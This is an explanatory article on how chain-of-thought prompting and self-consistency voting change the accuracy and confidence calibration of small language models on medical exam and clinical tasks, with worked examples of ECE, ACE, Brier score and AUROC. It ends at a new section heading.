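# Chain-of-thought, self-consistency and the calibration of language models on medical predictions

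## What it means for a medical model's confidence to be reliable

A language model that answers medical questions can give each answer a confidence, a number usually between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the answer is right. This number helps a doctor only if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Two common techniques are meant to improve a model's answers without retraining it. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer is chosen. Both techniques change the confidence as well as the answers.

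In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave MedGemma-4B an exam question asking which drug treats acute gout: (A) allopurinol, (B) colchicine, (C) probenecid or (D) febuxostat. MedGemma-4B is a medical model from Google with four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Under direct answering, where the prompt asks for just the letter, the model correctly chose B. The chain-of-thought prompt asked it to think step by step and then give a letter. The model wrote that allopurinol is for long-term prevention and that colchicine works for acute flares, then discussed colchicine's side effects and chose A. Sadanandan and Behzadan list allopurinol as contraindicated during an attack.

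Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no change to the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The answer letter at the end therefore depends on the reasoning before it, including any mistakes. The model also needs enough room to finish its reasoning. In another of Sadanandan and Behzadan's cases, a baby with thrush, the reasoning hit a limit of 256 tokens partway through the options, and the model gave a wrong answer that it had avoided when answering directly. Two cases are too few to show which way of asking is better.

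Self-consistency builds on chain-of-thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason before answering.
2. Sample several replies. Instead of taking the most probable token at every step, which yields the same text each time, the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that the chains of reasoning differ.
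3. Ignore the reasoning, count the final answers and return the most frequent one.

If the m replies end in answers a_1 to a_m, the method returns the answer a that maximises Σ 1(a_i = a), where 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, if ten replies to the gout question gave B seven times, A twice and C once, the method would return B. Wang and colleagues reason that correct chains of thought tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. They sampled 40 replies per question in their main experiments, but suggest starting with 5 or 10, which takes less computation and captures most of the gain.

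### Three sources of confidence

Token probability comes from inside the model. Before it writes anything, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program can read off the probabilities of the option letters. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, did this for the Spanish residency examination. If q_k is the probability of option k as the first token of the reply, they rescale the options so that they sum to 1:

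p_k = q_k / Σ q_j

The model's answer is the option with the largest p_k, and that p_k is its confidence. If A, B, C and D received probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens, the answer would be B, with a confidence of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. With four options, the confidence cannot fall below 0.25.

Rescaling can hide how little probability a model put on the answer letters. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found that Jais, an Arabic-centred model, put only about half of its probability on the Latin letters when the questions were in Arabic, because it often began its reply with an Arabic letter instead. For answers longer than a letter, the token probabilities can be averaged, as *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* does with a geometric mean,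 but a high average may reflect fluent wording more than a correct diagnosis. Both methods require the model's probabilities, which are easy to get from a downloaded model but sometimes unavailable from a commercial service.

Stated confidence needs no such access, because the user asks for a figure and the model writes one. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, first had the model answer, then gave it the question and its answer and asked for a certainty score. A single prompt can also ask for both. However, the figure is itself generated text. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, point out that it has no theoretical guarantee and may mix up instruction-following with uncertainty. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports a consistent tendency toward overconfidence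 and offers token probabilities as a promising alternative.

In self-consistency, the agreement rate is the share of sampled answers that match the winner of the vote, 0.7 in the invented gout example. Wang and colleagues found that it rose with accuracy on school mathematics problems and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. The rate can be calculated from the answers alone, so it works with any model, but it requires many samples, and ten samples can measure it only in steps of 0.1. It can also be calculated from repeated direct answers, without any reasoning. Testoni and Calixto used a related measure, the entropy of ten sampled answers, which depends on how the losing votes are spread as well as the size of the winning share.

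The costs differ enormously. Byun and colleagues counted the tokens that models wrote for questions about medical images, and their figures for questions with a closed set of answers give a sense of scale:

| Source of confidence | What it needs | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Access to probabilities | None beyond the answer itself |
| Stated confidence, one prompt | A request for a figure | 26 |
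| Stated confidence, two prompts | One extra request | 163 |
| Agreement rate, direct answers | Ten samples | 29 |
| Agreement rate, chain-of-thought | Ten samples with reasoning | 1,462 |

Byun and colleagues found that self-consistency needs at least about ten samples to be reliable, and they used twenty in their main experiments. Self-consistency takes a lot of compute because of the reasoning, since ten answers without reasoning take about as much compute as one stated confidence figure.

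### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, write the condition for a model's class predictions as a conditional probability. For a chosen answer it becomes

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases, for instance whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It doesn't depend on the absolute size of the scores. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example in which a model predicts a 7% risk for one patient and 1% for another, when the true risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the two patients correctly and gets their relative risk about right, but anyone who acted on the 7% would be badly misled.

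The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by confidence, and compares each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the fraction of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is their mean confidence. For example, suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 42 of them (70%) are correct. The second has 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them (65%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17.

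A simpler measure is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. In the same example it is 0.81 − 0.68 = 0.13. This is smaller than the ECE because the second bin's slight underconfidence offsets some of the first bin's overconfidence, whereas the ECE adds up errors in both directions. When a model is overconfident nearly everywhere, the two figures are almost equal. Mariya tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,816 English medical questions. Its mean confidence by token probability was 0.948 and its accuracy was 0.561, a gap of 0.387, and its ECE was 0.386. Most of the gap came from answers with confidence above 0.99. The model gave such answers to 68.9% of the questions and got 65.6% of those right, which contributes at least 0.23 to the gap.

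The Brier score works answer by answer and needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the probability given and y_i is 1 if the thing happened (here, if the answer was right) and 0 if not. A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one at 0.9 adds 0.81, while a wrong one at 0.6 adds 0.36. Squaring makes confident errors expensive. Lower is better, but the score isn't a pure measure of calibration. A model that gives 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, because it never tells its good answers from its bad ones.

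Some studies use a version of the Brier score that sums the squared differences over all the options and runs from 0 to 2. Mariya and Fernandez-de-Retana et al. both report this version, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Brier scores based on a single probability. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.806 on the English questions, worse than the 0.750 it would have scored by giving each of the four options 25%, even though it answered more than half of the questions correctly.

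Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The name refers to a plot, but the number has a plain meaning, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives as the probability that a randomly drawn correct example scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. To compute it, compare every right answer with every wrong one, counting a tie as half:

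AUROC = (1 / (R × W)) × Σ Σ [1(s_i > s_j) + ½ × 1(s_i = s_j)]

with R right answers scoring s_i and W wrong answers scoring s_j. Suppose three right answers have confidences 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have 0.90 and 0.60. Of the six pairs, four put the right answer ahead, one is a tie and one puts it behind, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A value of 0.5 means no separation at all. Halving all five confidences would leave the AUROC at exactly 0.75, though the calibration would of course be quite different.

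Studies therefore need to report both ECE and AUROC. On the Spanish examination, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B, a general Google model, with MedGemma-27B, which Google built from it by further medical training. The medical version's ECE was 0.026 lower, an apparent improvement, but its AUROC differed by only 0.002, well within the margin of error. Medical training had lowered the model's confidence across the board without making it better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The two measures can also move in opposite directions.

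### Why the bins matter

ECE depends partly on how it is measured, such as how the confidence scores are binned. Most studies divide the range from 0 to 1 into 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and Nixon and colleagues describe several problems with this.

Confidence scores tend to cluster near 1, so one or two bins determine almost all of the expected calibration error (ECE). Errors within a bin can also cancel. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.92 confidence, of which 95 are right, and 100 at 0.99, of which 96 are right. A bin from 0.9 to 1.0 contains all 200. Its mean confidence and its accuracy (191/200) are both 0.955, so the ECE is zero, even though the model is underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second.

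More bins would separate those two groups, but bins with few answers give noisy estimates. If a bin holds five answers at a confidence of 0.5, the closest possible accuracy is two or three out of five, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.1. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier, drew samples of 200 cases and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins. They consistently got a substantial ECE, even though the true calibration error was zero. They also found that bins holding equal numbers of cases give estimates closer to the true error than bins of equal width.

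Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses such equal-sized bins. Nixon and colleagues defined it over the probabilities of all the classes a model can choose between. For a single confidence score per answer it reduces to

ACE = (1/R) × Σ |acc_r − conf_r|

where R is now the number of bins and each holds the same number of answers. In the example of the 200 answers, two bins of 100 would give gaps of 0.03 and 0.03, and an ACE of 0.03 instead of zero. For Qwen2.5-7B on Mariya's English questions, roughly seven of ten equal-sized bins would fall above 0.99, where equal-width binning has only part of one bin.

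For raw confidence, the choice between ECE and ACE often makes very little difference. Byun and colleagues, who use ACE as their main measure, report an ECE of 0.340 and an ACE of 0.338 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also reads images. When a model is that overconfident, any binning will show it. The choice matters more once the error is small. After they adjusted stated confidence using labelled cases (recalibration), the ECE for closed questions, averaged over their models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, fell to 0.038, while the ACE remained at 0.109. A reader who saw only the ECE would think the problem nearly solved. However, the equal-sized bins used in ACE are awkward for agreement rates, because many answers share exactly the same score and a boundary between bins may have to separate tied answers.

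### Choosing an answer and estimating a risk

The questions discussed so far have an answer key. The model chooses an option, and its confidence is its estimate of how likely that option is to be correct. Hospitals also want a different kind of prediction, such as the chance that a patient will die during their stay. Here the probability is itself the prediction. A risk of 0.05 may be a very well-founded estimate that 5 in 100 such patients will die, so it doesn't mean that the model is unsure. No one can mark the estimate right or wrong for a single patient.

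Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) reject treating the probability of a word as such a risk. Their paper, *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, is subtitled "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate, before the test result comes in, that a patient has a disease. Testoni and Calixto summarise the paper as arguing that signals such as the entropy of the model's tokens suit diagnosis poorly, and add that its evidence came from a few models that are now outdated.

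The same formulas apply, except that y_i is now 1 if the patient had the outcome, not if the answer was right. This changes what AUROC means, so the two versions need separate names. Correctness AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Perioperative risk scores* defines outcome AUROC, which clinical researchers also call the c-statistic, as the probability that a randomly selected patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one who did not.

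Outcome AUROC and correctness AUROC can disagree on the same predictions. For example, a model might give two patients who survived predicted risks of death of 0.40 and 0.80, and two who died risks of 0.85 and 0.90. Both patients who died have higher risks than both survivors, so the outcome AUROC is 1.0. If the model predicts death whenever the risk is above 0.5, it is right about the first survivor with confidence 0.60, wrong about the second with confidence 0.80, and right about the two deaths with confidence 0.85 and 0.90. Only two of the three right answers have higher confidence than the wrong one, so the correctness AUROC is 0.67.

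When an outcome is rare, a model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. On a ward where one patient in ten dies, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0.10 has perfect calibration, a respectable Brier score of 0.09 and an outcome AUROC of 0.5, but it is useless for deciding whom to watch. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, addresses the opposite failure. It advises that a model with high AUROC but poor calibration and no net benefit over existing practice needs further work before clinical use.

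### The test sets and the models

Four collections of data supply much of the evidence:

- MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing examinations, chiefly the American one.
- MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance examinations and covers 21 subjects. The gout question is one of its items, as are the English questions in Mariya's study.
- PubMedQA asks research questions taken from the titles of biomedical papers, which the model must answer with yes, no or maybe from the abstract.
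- MIMIC-IV contains anonymised records of patients at a Boston hospital, and researchers use it to test predictions of outcomes such as death in hospital.

Of these, only MIMIC-IV records what happened to real patients. Confidence scores on the exam sets can reflect quirks in the questions. In the part of MedMCQA that Mariya used, the correct option was A for 33.7% of the questions, so a program that always answered A would beat random guessing by almost nine percentage points.

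The recurring models are Google's Gemma and its medical offshoot MedGemma, Meta's Llama, and Qwen, all of which anyone can download. "Small" here means about 10 billion parameters or fewer. That includes MedGemma-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, but not the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and MedGemma, which serve as comparisons.

Models of this size are useful to hospitals that cannot send patient data outside their own systems. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues note that these hospitals must run an open model on their own hardware, which also lets their staff inspect and audit it. They ran theirs on a single workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Mariya compressed the models to 4-bit precision and used a card with about 15 gigabytes. The drawback is lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered 62% of the Spanish questions correctly, compared with 74 to 76% for the three larger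 models in the same study.

A model that is wrong this often needs to indicate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Byun and colleagues warn that a wrong diagnosis given with 90% confidence may lead a doctor to skip laboratory tests or delay the right treatment. Exam scoring can quantify when an answer is worth giving. If a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong one loses *b* and a blank scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *b* / (*a* + *b*). The Spanish examination gives 3 points for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so the threshold is 25%. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that none of their four models could gain by leaving blanks, because even the least confident tenth of answers was right more than 25% of the time.

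Suppose that, in medicine, acting on a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as acting on a right answer does good. Answers must then be right 95% of the time to break even, and a cautious hospital might accept only those with confidence above 0.99. On Mariya's English questions, Qwen2.5-7B would have exceeded that threshold more than two thirds of the time, but only 65.6% of the accepted answers would have been right. The average net harm per accepted answer would have been almost six times the benefit of a right answer. The model's confidence was still informative. When Mariya kept only the fifth of the questions with the widest margin between the model's top two options, the error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. A hospital could use that ranking to decide which answers a doctor should check first, but 9.8% is still about twice the 5% error rate needed to break even.

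## What step-by-step reasoning and voting do to accuracy in small medical models

A change in accuracy also changes calibration if confidence stays the same. For example, lowering accuracy by six percentage points widens the overconfidence gap by six points. This is a particular problem for small models on medical questions. The two 7-billion-parameter models that Mariya tested in English and Arabic answered between 31% and 56% of questions correctly, and their raw confidence was already too high in all four combinations of model and language.

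### Results on exam questions

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, compared direct answering, chain-of-thought and voting on MIRAGE. MIRAGE contains 7,663 questions from MedMCQA, MedQA, PubMedQA and two other collections. They tested three general Gemma-3 models, with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, and the MedGemma versions of the two larger ones. The models answered without any reference text. For voting, the researchers sampled five chains of thought per question and broke ties at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of error of ±1.2 points.

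| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Five-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 |

Chain-of-thought lowered the accuracy of the two small general models by 6.9 and 3.9 points and raised that of the general 27B model by 3.1. MedGemma 4B's small drop is within the margin of error. Random guessing would score about 27.6% on MIRAGE, whose questions have two, three or four options. The 1B model did no better than this with chain-of-thought, so five such replies contained no useful signal for a vote to combine.

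Voting added 15.2 points to MedGemma 27B's chain-of-thought score. For a hospital with a small model, it is more useful to compare voting with direct answering, which costs about a fifteenth as much as a five-sample vote. Compared with direct answering, voting lowered the accuracy of both small general models and raised MedGemma 4B's by only 2.0 points.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula assume that chain-of-thought starts to help at about 8 billion parameters, but they tested no models between 4 and 27 billion. They also tested models on 655 questions from Israeli specialist examinations, where chain-of-thought again lowered the 1B model's accuracy by 6.9 points. Both 4B models lost less than two points, well within that test's margin of 4.1 points.

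Other comparisons have found gains from chain-of-thought. In *CLEAR* (2026), most of 17 models improved on MedMCQA, MedQA and cases from the medical journal JAMA. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), the mean accuracy of six models rose from 0.196 to 0.226 on a clinical inference test of only 40 items, and a small Llama model gained more than most.

### Answers lost in scoring

Sadanandan and Behzadan found a much larger loss for MedGemma 4B. On 4,183 MedMCQA questions, its accuracy fell from 47.6% with direct answering to 41.9% with chain-of-thought. Reasoning turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss was 238 questions, but the outcome changed on 30% of the test.

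MIRAGE also includes 4,183 MedMCQA questions, very probably the same ones, yet Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula found that MedGemma 4B lost only 0.6 points with reasoning on MIRAGE as a whole. If both results came from the same set-up, the model would have had to gain about 5.5 points from reasoning on the rest of MIRAGE. It seems more likely that the set-ups differed in a way that affected the results.

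One possible explanation is how Sadanandan and Behzadan collected the answers. They stopped every reply at 256 tokens, and their program recorded the first valid answer in the text. A reply that works through the options in order starts with "A)". In the case of the baby with thrush, the reply opened with "A) Tuberculosis", reached the token limit while discussing option B, and was recorded as an A. Across the whole test, chain-of-thought raised the share of A answers from 45.9% to 52.3%, although A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions.

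Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that parsing cannot explain the loss of accuracy, because their program failed to find an answer in only 1.4% of direct replies and 2.1% of chain-of-thought replies. But those rates don't include replies where the program extracted a letter that the model never gave as its final answer, which seems to have happened in the thrush case.

There are other signs that this set-up lost correct answers:

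- Google's own *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4B model 55.7% on MedMCQA and 73.4% on PubMedQA. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured 47.6% and 45.8%. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, who also supplied the PubMedQA abstracts and asked for a direct answer, got 73.1%.
- When Sadanandan and Behzadan skipped the written reply and simply picked the option letter with the highest token probability, accuracy rose to 51.8%. That is 4.2 points above direct answering and 9.9 above chain-of-thought.
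- Their results for reordered options disagree with each other. Accuracy was 27.3% after a random shuffle in one experiment but averaged 45.1% over four orderings in another.

The 5.7-point fall therefore probably overstates how much reasoning itself lowered MedGemma 4B's accuracy. The fall was also measured on a model that Google has since replaced. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the newer 4B version scores higher on MedMCQA, at 59.8%, but lower on PubMedQA, at 67.6%.

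Scoring problems cannot explain the small Gemma models' accuracy losses on MIRAGE. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula used a second language model to compare each reply with the correct answer, and its verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 198 of 200 replies. Their program failed to extract an answer from 0.5% to 2% of replies. Even if all of those replies had been right, the most affected model would have gained only two percentage points.

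### Missing knowledge

Reasoning can only help if the model has information to reason from. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula in effect tested this by asking 1,000 PubMedQA questions twice, first without the abstract that contains the answer and then with it. The margin of error is 2.9 points.

| Model | No abstract: direct | No abstract: chain-of-thought | Abstract: direct | Abstract: chain-of-thought | Abstract: vote |
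|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 40.2 | 18.0 | 58.5 | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 24.2 | 20.1 | 60.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 33.4 | 24.2 | 73.1 | 56.2 | 74.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 21.2 | 18.1 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 43.3 | 35.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 75.2 |

Chain-of-thought lowered the score of every model, including the two large ones, when the abstract was left out, but only MedGemma 4B got worse when it was included. This is the best evidence suggesting that the harm depends on the information available to the model as well as on its size.

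Most of the scores without the abstract, however, are below the 33% expected from random guessing among yes, no and maybe, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain them. The models may have answered "maybe", or given no definite answer, because they had no study to go on. Reasoning could make such responses more common, and the scoring would count them as wrong even though they would be sensible.

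In mathematics, by contrast, writing out the working helped. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open models for final answers only, but many wrote out their working anyway. On the competition problems where models did this, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% on the same problems when the researchers started the answer for them and stopped them a few words later. A mathematics problem usually contains what the model needs to work out the answer, while a question about which drug treats acute gout mostly requires recalling a fact. Sadanandan and Behzadan got their best MedMCQA result from MedGemma 4B when it wrote nothing.

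Ariel and colleagues also show that the benefit of chain-of-thought can look smaller than it is if a model does hidden reasoning when asked for a direct answer. With chain-of-thought, one commercial model gained 2.7 points over its answers when asked to reply directly, but 16.0 points over its answers when it had no room to reason. This is probably a minor problem for the MIRAGE results, because Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula report that their direct replies were about 20 tokens long.

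### Errors that build up

A model with the right knowledge can also answer wrongly when an early mistake in its reasoning carries through to the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan examined 200 of the cases in which chain-of-thought did harm. In 34.5% of them the model mentioned the correct concept but misapplied it, and in 25.6% it contradicted itself. In one reply, the model correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

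The paper calls long-winded reasoning the main pattern because 90.7% of these replies ran past 500 characters. That figure means little without the length of the replies in which reasoning helped, which the paper doesn't report.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, provide a better test of the effect of reasoning length. They ran 95 models on 87 tasks, including classifying notes, extracting facts and writing summaries, drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Chain-of-thought lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. The researchers sorted the replies of four models by length and compared chain-of-thought with direct answering on the same items. The loss grew with the length of the reasoning, and for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it rose from roughly 5% of the direct-answering score to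 roughly 15%.

The comparison used the same items, so question difficulty alone can't explain the link between long replies and errors. Length still may not cause the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more. Two other findings suggest that the reasoning drifts from the patient's record. Losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text, and wrong replies contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations. But the three models of publicly known size in the length analysis each have at least 70 billion parameters, so applying these findings to small models is an extrapolation.

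Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker models suffer more. Chain-of-thought cost the strongest fifth of the models 5.8% of their direct score on average and the weakest fifth 9.9%. These are relative losses, though, and the same drop in points is a larger fraction of a low score. The five models from the MIRAGE comparison are all in this study too, and in points they show no such trend:

| Model | Change on MIRAGE | Change on clinical text |
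|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | −6.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −3.9 | −0.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.1 | −2.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | +1.8 | −2.6 |

The large models that gained on exam questions lost the most on clinical text, and the 4B models lost the least. Among other small models, BioMistral-7B, a medical model, lost 9.6 points while a recent version of Qwen3-4B gained 2.2. Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model will be harmed, so a hospital would have to test its own model on its own kind of task.

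Some written reasoning may not affect the answer. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* describes many replies that seem to explain an answer the model had already reached. These replies repeat figures or clinicians' statements from the case without applying the formal criteria the task required.

### What voting can repair

Voting can correct mistakes that vary from one sample to the next, but it favours whichever answer the model produces most often, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each chain of thought has a 60% chance of reaching the right one. A majority vote over five independent chains will be right 68% of the time. If each chain has a 40% chance, the vote will be right only 32% of the time.

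Voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, and the averages rose only because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these smaller losses.

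*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the same two effects in Gemma-3 1B and a Qwen model half its size, using five samples per mathematics problem. Compared with a single chain of thought, voting corrected 4% to 12.5% of the answers and spoiled 3% to 10.5%, depending on the model version and the test. In 80 to 90% of the spoiled cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. The uncompressed Gemma-3 1B gained seven points from voting on school mathematics but nothing on MIRAGE. Voting can therefore help a model of this size, but only if its individual answers are right often enough.

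When MedGemma 4B answered PubMedQA questions with the abstract provided, chain-of-thought lowered its accuracy from 73.1% to 56.2%, and voting raised it to 74.3%. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula infer that the model's mistakes were varied enough for the vote to filter them out. If each chain independently had a 56.2% chance of being right on every question, and the two wrong answers were equally likely, a five-sample vote would be right about 71% of the time. Real questions differ in difficulty, which usually makes the gain smaller. The recovery is therefore about as large as voting alone could produce, and something else may have contributed. The two conditions also differed in temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), which was 0.2 for the single chain and 0.7 for the votes.

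They also hypothesise that the original fall occurred because medical training had narrowed the 4B model's replies towards confident, template-like answers, which reasoning then reinforced. This is hard to reconcile with the recovery, because if the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, voting would select it. The hypothesis fits the results of the Israeli examination better, where MedGemma 4B scored 37.3% with direct answering, 36.9% with chain-of-thought and 37.0% with voting.

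## How chain-of-thought prompting changes the model's confidence in a single answer

Apart from its effect on accuracy, chain-of-thought changes the confidence itself, and it affects token probability and stated confidence differently.

### Why written reasoning raises token probability

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning before the answer letter, so the letter's probability depends on that reasoning. If colchicine is option B and the model has just argued for colchicine, it assigns "B" a high probability whether or not the argument is sound.

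The table shows how this could work for the gout question, where the correct answer is B. The probabilities are invented.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After an argument for B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| After an argument for A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Suppose the model answers 60% of questions like this one correctly, so its direct confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that 60% of its chains of thought lead to the right option and 40% to a wrong one. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy is still 60%, but confidence is 0.98 every time, so the overconfidence gap grows from 0 to 0.38.

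Let x be the question, r a chain of thought and a an answer. The probability that chain-of-thought prompting ends in answer a is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r),

where the sum runs over all the chains the model could write. The token probability at the end of one chain is only the last factor, P(a | x, r). It leaves out P(r | x), the chance that the model writes this chain and not another, and in the example nearly all of the uncertainty is there. Sampling many chains and counting their answers estimates the whole sum.

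*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the preceding words may fully justify an extremely high token probability. For example, a correct calculation rules out every option but one. Calibration worsens when confidence rises more than accuracy does.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested how chain-of-thought prompting affects confidence on MMLU, a collection of more than 15,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. They asked seven models for just the answer's letter, then for at least three steps of reasoning followed by the letter, and used token probability as the measure of confidence. Accuracy generally rose with reasoning. Confidence rose in all seven models, and more on wrong answers than on right ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since confidence in right answers was already higher and had less room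 to rise.

The table gives the ECE for all questions, and then for the questions where a model chose the same option both ways.

| Model | All: direct | All: chain-of-thought | Same option: direct | Same option: chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
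| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The last two columns test the mechanism better because they cover only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy on these questions was identical, so only the change in confidence can have changed the ECE, which rose in all seven models. Over all questions, calibration improved slightly in the two OpenAI models but not in the five open models. The OpenAI models presumably gained enough accuracy to make up for their higher confidence.

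One of Fu and colleagues' medical examples doesn't fit the simple mechanism, because the model's confidence rose even though its reasoning didn't support its answer. The question asked which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that all four were symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), and then chose bradycardia, the correct answer. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. In another example, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. If that pattern were common, token probability could still rank answers fairly well, but the differences separating right answers from wrong ones would lie in a narrow band near 1.

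Chain-of-thought may also make confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found this for scores based on token probability, even where accuracy improved. It tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on general questions about images. In one example, the correct measurement was 2 inches and the model answered 3. Its probability for "3" rose as the reasoning converged on that figure, and ended higher than when the model had answered directly.

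Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning, because the reasoning settles the answer before the model states it. Their masking experiments were consistent with this explanation. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so wordiness was not the cause.

Chain-of-thought prompting also made token probabilities less useful for detecting errors in an 8-billion-parameter model answering school science questions. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, after chain-of-thought, the model's wrong answers had token probabilities about as high as its answers overall. The reasoning text may still contain some of the lost information about whether an answer is correct. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined image-reading models that reason at length before answering. The entropy of their answers detected errors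 worse than chance, while the entropy of their reasoning text detected them with an AUROC of 0.786.

### How reasoning can sway stated confidence

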